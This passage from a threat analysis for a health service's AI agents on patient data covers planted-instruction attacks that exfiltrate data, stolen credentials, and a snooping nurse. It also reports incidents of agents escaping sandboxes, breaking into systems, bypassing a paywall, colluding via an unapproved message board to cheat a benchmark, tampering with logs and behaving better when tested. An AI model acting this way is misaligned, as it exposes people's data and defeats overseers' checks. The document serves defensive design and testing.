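Other assistants have had the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained invisible instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports a similar leak of work tickets and documents, despite an organisation-wide control on web searches. These were all researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals succeed.

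### Why approving the task does not help

Suppose someone sends the health service a referral letter for a real patient that hides an instruction for the agent to send patients' results to a web address. At the connection stage, the panel has already approved access to outside letters. At the search stage, a high potassium result flags the patient, and software allows the agent to open the letter. A human approver would have allowed this too, because the patient, the result and the reason are all genuine.

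The attack begins at the reading stage, when the letter enters the agent's context. From then on, the health service should assume that the attacker chooses what the agent does. The permissions still limit the agent to flagged patients, and each patient is handled in a separate context, so the agent sees only one person's details. At the use stage, the agent can write only to the nurses' list, in fixed codes. It has no tool for sending the results anywhere else, and the gateway blocks any attempt to do so.

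Limits on outbound channels work even if the model doesn't detect the attack, but they have to cover every channel. EchoLeak got past a list of allowed domains because one of them would fetch data for an outsider. The health service should show the nurses' list as plain text, so that no browser loads an image from it, and turn off the agent's ability to run code. It also needs to know whether the model company's servers can open web addresses. In ShadowLeak the request came from the model company's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing in its network records.

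As Faisal points out, each ability Copilot gained became another way for data to leave. Microsoft can't simply remove these abilities, because people want an office assistant to write documents and show pictures. The health service has an easier job, since its agents only have to produce a list.

The gateway can raise an alarm as soon as it refuses a request, but if data leaves by a route the gateway doesn't cover, the health service may never find out.

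A planted instruction can also hide a patient from the nurses, so they check a sample of the patients the agent leaves out. Suppose letters lead the agent to leave out 200 of the day's 300 flagged patients, and nurses check 50 of the 200 at random. They have a 25% chance of checking the hidden patient on any given day, and need 11 days for a 95% chance of checking that patient at least once. This is too slow for a dangerous potassium level, so the most serious results should go on the list regardless of what the letters contain.

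Planted text can last even longer if the agent saves it. The United Nations University (UNU) describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let a web page write instructions into the assistant's memory, where they survived password changes. Microsoft released a fix in August 2026, eight months after researchers reported the flaw. The specimen authorisation prevents planted text from being saved this way by banning saved notes.

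### The Klue breach and an attack by an AI agent

The second attacker has stolen the agent's credentials or taken control of its connector, and wants as many records as possible. This attacker doesn't need to mislead the model and may never use it.

Klue, a company that helps sales teams track their competitors, held OAuth tokens that connected its product to customers' Salesforce databases and other services. In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue with a single service-account credential, stole the tokens and used them to copy customers' data directly, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. More than a dozen organisations, including security companies such as LastPass and Recorded Future, confirmed that they were affected. Klue's chief executive blamed a "compromised legacy credential", according to eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes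 Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms*.

Securitricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026) reports that the copying took about 24 hours in total, with bursts of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Nudge Security says Salesforce limits each request to 2,000 records, so one such burst could in theory have collected almost 2 million records, as many as the health service has patients. The real number was probably much lower, because some requests failed and others would have returned only a few records.

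An AI agent's connector holds the same kind of token as Klue's product, which was not itself an AI agent. An earlier FINRA *Cybersecurity Alert* concerns an attack that used data from Salesloft Drift, a platform that links an AI chat agent to Salesforce or Google Workspace.

In the Spanish case, the attacker used an AI agent. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, a September 2026 post, describes the first such breach that an organisation had reported to the authority. The agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then found flaws in the application on its own, which let it open invoices and change personal data. The account comes from the affected organisation, and the AEPD had not yet analysed it. The post does not explain how the agent got a working login.

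### What short-lived credentials would have changed

The table shows the most that a thief could take from the health service with different credentials, assuming the connector itself is still secure.

| What the thief has | Most patients exposed | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent key with no cap | 2 million, in little more than 15 minutes at the fastest Klue rate | When staff cancel the key |
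| A permanent key with a cap of 5,000 patients a day | 35,000 in a week | When staff cancel the key |
| A token for one task | 300 | After ten minutes |
| A token for one query about one patient | 1 | After the query |

At the connection stage, the thief takes over access that the panel approved for someone else. An expiry date helps because organisations forget old connections. Beazley Security (2026) told past and current Klue customers to assume that attackers had got into their Salesforce data. If Klue's old credential had expired, the attackers would have needed another way in. The AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) similarly warns about accounts that stay active after an employee leaves.

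At the search stage, the thief writes new queries, and a token tied to one task would block most of them. The Klue attackers took support cases as well as business contacts. A token limited to the fields a sales tool needs might have protected at least the support cases.

Short-lived access tokens alone might not have ended the copying. Nudge Security reports that the attackers sometimes used refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The health service's vault should therefore check that the task is still running before it issues another token, and the token should work only from the connector's own computer. Beazley Security recommends a simpler version of this location restriction, in which the database accepts connections only from known addresses.

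In the Spanish case, expiry could have helped only if the agent had used an old or stolen login. It would not have fixed the flaws the agent found afterwards. The database should refuse any change to a record from a read-only account, like the one the health service gives its agents, whatever is wrong with the application.

The limits on the agent's output don't help at the reading and use stages against a thief who reads the rows directly and keeps them on another computer, where no deletion order will remove them.

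Detection therefore has to be quick, and counting different patients works better than counting queries. The health service's agents normally run about 417 queries every 15 minutes, so another 1,000 might look like a busy morning. If the database suspends access after queries covering 500 different patients in an hour, a thief can avoid the limit only by working slowly and getting less data. The hourly comparison between the database's own count and the log should then reveal queries that belong to no task. In *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026), Francisco Pérez Bes of the AEPD argues that organisations need to respond at machine speed, which supports making the suspension automatic.

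A compromised connector is worse than a stolen token because an attacker who controls it can request valid tokens, write false log entries and ignore any cap that the connector enforces. The attacker could also open any patient's letters by flagging that patient, since the connector writes the table of flags. The database should instead create the flags itself from the laboratory results and do its own counting. Even then, the attacker can read the records of patients with overdue tests, up to the hourly limit, until somebody notices.

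### An operator with a plausible reason

The third person has a legitimate account, knows the rules and wants to find out about one individual. In 2018, dozens of employees at the Haga Hospital in The Hague opened a well-known patient's file without needing to. The Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000 the following year, partly because it did not check its access logs often enough. A court later reduced the fine. Someone who looks at a former partner's file is much easier to miss than someone who looks at a celebrity's, and may do it again, as did many of the hospital employees in Jiang, Culbertson and Bai's study who received no warning.

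Suppose a nurse on the follow-up team wants to know about his former partner's health. He passes the connection stage because the panel approved the agent for his team. At the search stage, the rules forbid a search by name, but he has her patient number from an old appointment letter. If she has no abnormal result, the database returns nothing and the safeguards have prevented the harm, but his search meets every rule if she has an overdue potassium test.

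At the reading stage, the agent opens her letters and logs its reason as "check whether a letter arranges a repeat test". The reason is plausible and even true, but it doesn't explain why the nurse chose her, and asking for a fuller reason would only produce more text. At the use stage, the fixed codes hide the contents of the letters from him. But he now knows about her test result, and her place on the list gives him an excuse to open her full file in the hospital's ordinary records system.

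The reviewer therefore needs facts that neither the nurse nor the agent wrote. Here are three searches with the same stated reason and the same kind of test result.

| | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the patient | The daily schedule | A nurse | A nurse |
| Treatment relationship | The team was responsible for the patient | The kidney clinic had asked this nurse to check | Another nurse was already handling the case |
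| Time | During the scheduled run | During the nurse's shift | Two hours after the nurse's shift |
| What happened next | A nurse phoned the patient | The nurse booked a test | Nothing |
| Reviewer's decision | Proper | Proper | Ask the nurse to explain |

In most hospital work, a treatment relationship is the most useful of these facts, but it is weak evidence here because the follow-up team is responsible for every patient on its list. The reviewer learns more from the rota, the allocation of patients to nurses and the action taken after the search. Personnel data can add a shared address or an emergency contact. Some honest searches will look odd, especially in a small town where nurses know many of their patients. If 2% of the 400 daily named-person searches are honest but look odd, the reviewer will have eight extra cases a day, which will take about 40 minutes in total to examine.

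Reviewers read these searches the next day, by which time the nurse has learned what he wanted to know. It would be better to stop operators from choosing patients. The hospital could take every patient from the daily schedule and assign them to nurses by rota. When a clinic phones with an urgent question, a second nurse would have to start the search. This would cause a short delay, and two nurses who are friends could still collude. These changes also don't restrict access to the ordinary records system, so the hospital has to audit access there as well.

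### The three threats and the safeguards

| Safeguard | Planted instructions | Stolen credentials or connector | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the deployment and task | No help | Ends forgotten access if it expires | No help if the search fits the task |
| Permissions on rows and columns | Limit what can leak | Limit what a thief can take | Prevent searches for patients with no overdue test |
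| Short-lived, task-bound credentials | No help | Prevent most reuse of a stolen token | No help |
| Hourly limit on patients | Limits a large leak | Limits the loss, if the database enforces it | No help |
| Fixed output and closed outbound channels | Prevent data from leaving | No help | Hide the contents of letters |
| Query log and alarms | Detect refused attempts at once | Detect unexplained queries within an hour | Record the search but not the motive |
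| Review against outside facts | Finds hidden patients, but may take 11 days | Helps to establish what the thief took | Detects most misuse the next day |

### An exercise for each threat

Staff can run all three exercises with invented patients, so that a failure exposes nobody.

**Planted instructions.** Testers first replace the model with a simple program that tries to send an invented record out by every available route, including images, saved files and code. This shows what would happen if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The safeguards pass if nothing reaches a server the testers have set up outside the hospital. The testers then give the real agent 300 letters containing instructions planted by people who know the defences. Again nothing may get out, every refused attempt must raise an alarm within an hour, and no patient with a dangerous result may disappear from the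 list. If all 300 attacks fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar letters would succeed, but a new kind of attack might succeed more often. The first test doesn't depend on the kind of attack, but it covers only the routes the testers thought of.

To test the safeguards against stolen credentials, security staff copy a working token and try to use it. It must fail from another computer and after it has expired, and from the connector's own computer it must return nothing outside the task. The staff then act as an attacker who controls the connector. The database must cut them off at 500 patients, and within an hour their colleagues must cancel every credential the connector holds, including those for connections no longer in use.

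**Dishonest operator.** Twenty volunteers each try to look up two invented acquaintances, one with an overdue test and one without. The testers add matching facts to the copies of the personnel data and rota that reviewers use, and don't tell the reviewers which searches are part of the exercise. All 20 searches for people without an overdue test must fail. A colleague or reviewer must stop or identify at least 18 of the other 20 by the end of the next day, while questioning no more than 20 honest searches a day. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%, so the health service should repeat the exercise each time it renews the authorisation and combine the results.

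## Testing the safeguards against agents that exceed their task

The other three threat models don't require an attacker or a dishonest operator. An agent may take more data than its task requires, several agents may together collect data that no single agent is allowed to have, or an agent may misreport its own work. Most of the known cases come from security tests in which agents had the skills and tools to break into systems. These cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often a hospital's agent would do it.

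### An agent that escaped from a test

An agent can over-reach with nothing more than a task to finish and some access that happens to help. On 25 October 2026 an AI agent got into an internal tool that sales staff at WorkOS, a company that sells login software, used to look up customers. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk, including phone numbers, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from support conversations. WorkOS said in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that the agent belonged to a security researcher who was running cybersecurity tests, and that it had escaped from its isolated test environment.

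WorkOS found four gaps in its own defences. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, which accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers and set no limit on the rate of requests. Monitoring also failed to detect the agent for five days, until an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the bulk copying had ended. The company had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a platform with stronger controls.

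WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), discussed the incident alongside a rise in attacks by AI agents. Four days later, after the researcher had come forward, the company said that nobody had acted with malicious intent. The requests in its logs were the same under both explanations, so a data holder must be able to stop an agent without first knowing its purpose.

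An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to those logs, which is good evidence that the agent was the researcher's. But according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), neither side has publicly explained how the agent escaped, and WorkOS has not said which model the agent used. The agent may have been trying to complete its test, but nobody has shown this. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that no copy of the data remains.

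### Access that the holders never noticed

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a warning in its *Advisories* on 15 October after AI developers reported that their models had reached live systems in India during research and testing on the internet. The models had read business records, including personal data, according to the developers. The agents used credentials and connection settings that people had left exposed, for instance in public code. Unlike WorkOS, the affected organisations did not detect the access. Agents in separate operations also found and used the same exposed credential, so stopping one agent achieves little while the credential still works.

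These cases don't show how often organisations miss such access. They came from the developers' own reviews, which might leave out organisations that blocked an agent at its first attempt and would leave out any intrusion the developers overlooked. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's observation that governments depend on AI companies to report these breaches voluntarily. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones. That would help people only after an agent had read their data.

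Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four break-ins by AI models after a mistake in the set-up. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute left internet access on deliberately when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both settings the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so nine in 43 is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

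In another case, much closer to office work, Anthropic's staff were using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Claude requested an access token from a state website in Georgia and used it to query vote counts that the state normally sells, though nobody had told it to get past a paywall. An old version of the website issued such tokens to visitors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). The counts did not identify any voters. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists working around a token or fee as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the effects of the known cases as minimal. But the website's permissions allowed a query that nobody had authorised, and the same weakness in a medical archive would have given the agent access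 to patients' letters.

In several of these cases the holder had never authorised the agent to access the store and did not know the agent existed, so the holder's approval panel, purpose statement and rules for its own agents had no effect. The outcome depended on whether the agent could reach the store, which credentials the store accepted, how much data it would release and whether anyone was monitoring it.

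### A repeat test at a private clinic

The health service's own agent could over-reach in a similar way. Suppose a patient has a high potassium result and no repeat test in the laboratory database. The agent writes in its working notes that a private clinic may have repeated the test. In the appointment system, it finds a comment where a technician wrote down the password for an old copy of the letters archive.

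At the connection stage, the panel never considered this archive because everyone had forgotten it. The specimen authorisation gives the agent only one connector, so the agent can use the password only if it can also run code or open other network connections. If it can, the search leaves no entry in the query log. At the reading stage, all the patient's letters enter the context, including psychiatric ones that the gateway would have withheld. At the use stage, the agent correctly reports that the clinic repeated the test. The nurses have no reason to complain, because this answer is better than the ones they usually get.

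The best prevention is to close every route to the archive except the gateway and to make the archive refuse all other connections. Staff should also search for forgotten copies of patient data and exposed passwords, starting from the data rather than the list of approved agents. The agent also needs an output code such as "could not determine", so that it can finish the task without finding the missing letter.

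The gateway could also end a task when an agent tries a credential that the vault did not issue. Anthropic has built a classifier, software that sorts actions into types, to do something similar in its test environments. When the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the gateway ended a task in a hospital, someone would have to restart the search to cover the patients whose records the agent had not yet checked.

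A decoy password can detect overreach that an agent's answers don't reveal. Staff leave it where an agent might come across it, and it opens only a store of invented patient records. No legitimate task needs it, so a single use justifies an alarm. If the agent at WorkOS had tried such a decoy, an alarm might have gone off on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed the agent.

None of this stops an agent from reading all five of a patient's permitted letters when the first has already answered the question. Volume caps also leave a gap: if the database allows 500 patients an hour and 5,000 a day, an intruder who goes unnoticed for five days can still take 25,000 patients' records. A forgotten copy of the data probably has no cap.

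### An unapproved message board

Limits on each agent work only if the agents stay separate. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with each agent in its own sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

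The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They appear to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring system worked.

Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. OpenAI could redact their report, but beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The findings are therefore good evidence about that week, but agents that look for missed blood tests have far less reason to break into anything. The failure to isolate the agents is more relevant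 to a hospital. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and a hospital could be just as wrong about which of its agents can communicate.

### Limits on the task and on the patient

Even if every agent keeps to its own limit, the agents' combined searches can exceed what anyone approved. The health service therefore needs to count in three ways.

| What the limit applies to | Example | What it misses |
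|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 300 patients a day | 1,200 agents could together read 360,000 patients' records |
| The task | 300 patients, however many agents share the work | Several tasks that each read part of the same patient's record |
| The patient | Which fields any agents have read from one record | Searches that read a little about many patients |

The limit on the patient is the least familiar. Suppose the health service also uses a pharmacy agent, which reads prescriptions, and a billing agent, which reads addresses. Let *F*₁(*p*), *F*₂(*p*) and *F*₃(*p*) be the fields about patient *p* that the follow-up, pharmacy and billing agents have received. Each set is within that agent's authorisation. But if the agents exchange what they have read, each may end up with all three sets, so the health service also needs a single authorisation *A* for which

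*F*₁(*p*) ∪ *F*₂(*p*) ∪ *F*₃(*p*) ⊆ *A*

No authorisation covers a patient's test results, prescriptions and home address together, so the combination breaks the rules.

The gateway can enforce this condition only for agents that it knows can exchange messages. To cover agents that have found a channel of their own, it also needs a count for each patient that includes every agent in the organisation. The gateway should alert a reviewer when several agents open one patient's record within an hour and no appointment, prescription or new result explains it. Using the count to block searches would disrupt ordinary work, because pharmacy and billing have good reasons to read about the same patient in the same week. Patients with several illnesses will cause some false alarms, and ten a day would add 50 minutes to the reviewers' work.

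At the connection stage, the panel normally considers one deployment at a time, so it should also see a list of the other agents that can reach the same patients' records. At the search stage, each query passes its own checks, and only the shared counts can reveal the problem. At the reading stage, separate contexts keep the pieces of information apart, provided every message between agents goes through the gateway. At the use stage, software can compare what leaves each agent's context with what the log shows entering it. If the follow-up agent's output mentions a prescription it never retrieved, the agent either got the information from somewhere else, inferred it or invented it.

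Some combinations will still get through, because permitted answers can imply a forbidden one, and two staff members can merge their lists in a spreadsheet that no gateway monitors.

### When the agent's account is false

In the last threat model, an agent hides or misreports what it did, or behaves better when there are signs of checking. A reviewer doesn't need to decide whether this is deliberate, because the record is wrong either way.

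Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents tried to deceive the scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. Anthropic's case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both reported in late 2026 that recent models often suspect they are in a test. Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks that it takes to be real. In 300 tests it will fail to recognise about 15, and the chance that all 15 are clean is

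0.98^15 ≈ 0.74

If the agent recognised most of the tests, the testers would have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one violation, compared with 99.8% if it recognised none. They would need about 3,000 tests to raise the 26% to 95%. The rates in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure, so it is hard to say how much evidence any clean result provides.

At the connection stage, the panel should ask what the permissions would allow if the agent behaved as badly as possible, and treat good test results as supporting evidence. At the search and reading stages, the query log shows what the agent requested and received, even if the agent reports something different. At the use stage, the system that receives the results should keep its own record of what arrived. The agent must not be able to change this record or the query log. Reviewers should check the agent's summary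 of the task and its stated reasons for a search against these records.

Reviewers can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in daily work. If the gateway refuses one query in 1,000 during tests and one in 100 on the wards, the tests are a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use. The difference may have a harmless cause, such as messier records on the wards, but the panel should not renew the authorisation on the basis of those tests.

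The outside records can't show how the agent interpreted what it read. If the agent reads in a letter that the clinic cancelled a repeat test but reports "repeat test found", the query, the rows and the output code will all look normal. Only someone who reads the letter can find the error, so nurses need to keep checking a sample of the patients the agent leaves out.

### Whether newer models make the safeguards unnecessary

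Some of these problems may become rarer as models improve. Suppose an older model uses credentials or files from outside its task in 40% of the test cases where it has the opportunity, and a newer one does so in 3%. That would be a good reason to prefer the newer model.

At the health service's scale, though, a low rate can still produce many incidents. If 1% of its roughly 3,150 daily tasks gave an agent such an opportunity, the older model would over-reach about 13 times a day and the newer one about once a day, or some 170 times during a six-month authorisation. All three percentages are invented, but a well-built gateway would give either model fewer opportunities, which is a reason to keep the gateway.

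This kind of test also wouldn't cover an agent that reads too many permitted letters or combines its results with another agent's. If the newer model is better at recognising tests, some of its improvement may not carry over to real use.

A hospital can choose the model its own agent uses, but it can't control agents run by researchers, suppliers or criminals, which may use older models or have their safeguards switched off. Better behaviour by its own agent would not have protected an organisation in WorkOS's position.

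### The remaining threats and how to rehearse them

| Threat | What prevents it | What detects it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reach | Closed routes, credentials limited to the task and a permitted way to leave a task unfinished | Decoy passwords and alarms on first access | Unneeded reading within the permissions |
| Combined action | Shared limits on the task and the patient, and a gateway for all messages | Counts for each patient, and facts in an output that the agent never retrieved | Inference, and people who merge lists |
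| Concealment | Records that the agent can't change | Differences between the agent's account and outside records, and between tests and daily work | False conclusions from letters that it was allowed to read |

To test whether the agent exceeds its task, staff give it 300 tasks about invented patients that it can't complete with its permissions, and leave a decoy password where it can find it. The safeguards pass only if no query reaches anything outside the authorisation and every use of the decoy raises an alarm within five minutes. A second team then searches from the internet for any tool that reaches patient data. The hospital fails if the team can open even one record, or if nobody notices the team's first successful login. Bot Mutiny reports that since 3 November WorkOS has regularly tested its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the tool the researcher had used.

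To test the safeguards against agents acting together, testers use 20 simple programs instead of AI agents, so that the result doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The programs share one task, and each has its own limit of 300 patients. Together they request the records of 2,000 invented patients, and the gateway must stop them at 300 patients in total. Three programs with different authorisations then read different parts of one invented patient's record and try to pass them to each other. The gateway must block the messages, and a reviewer must receive an alert about the patient within an hour.

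The concealment exercise tests the system records rather than the model. Staff take 50 completed tasks that used invented patients and replace the agent's summary of each with a false one. Reviewers who don't know what was changed then use records from the gateway, the database and the receiving systems to work out which patient records the agent read and where the results went. They must find the discrepancy in all 50 tasks. If they do, the health service can be 95% confident that they would find at least 94% of similar discrepancies, whether or not the agent can recognise a test.
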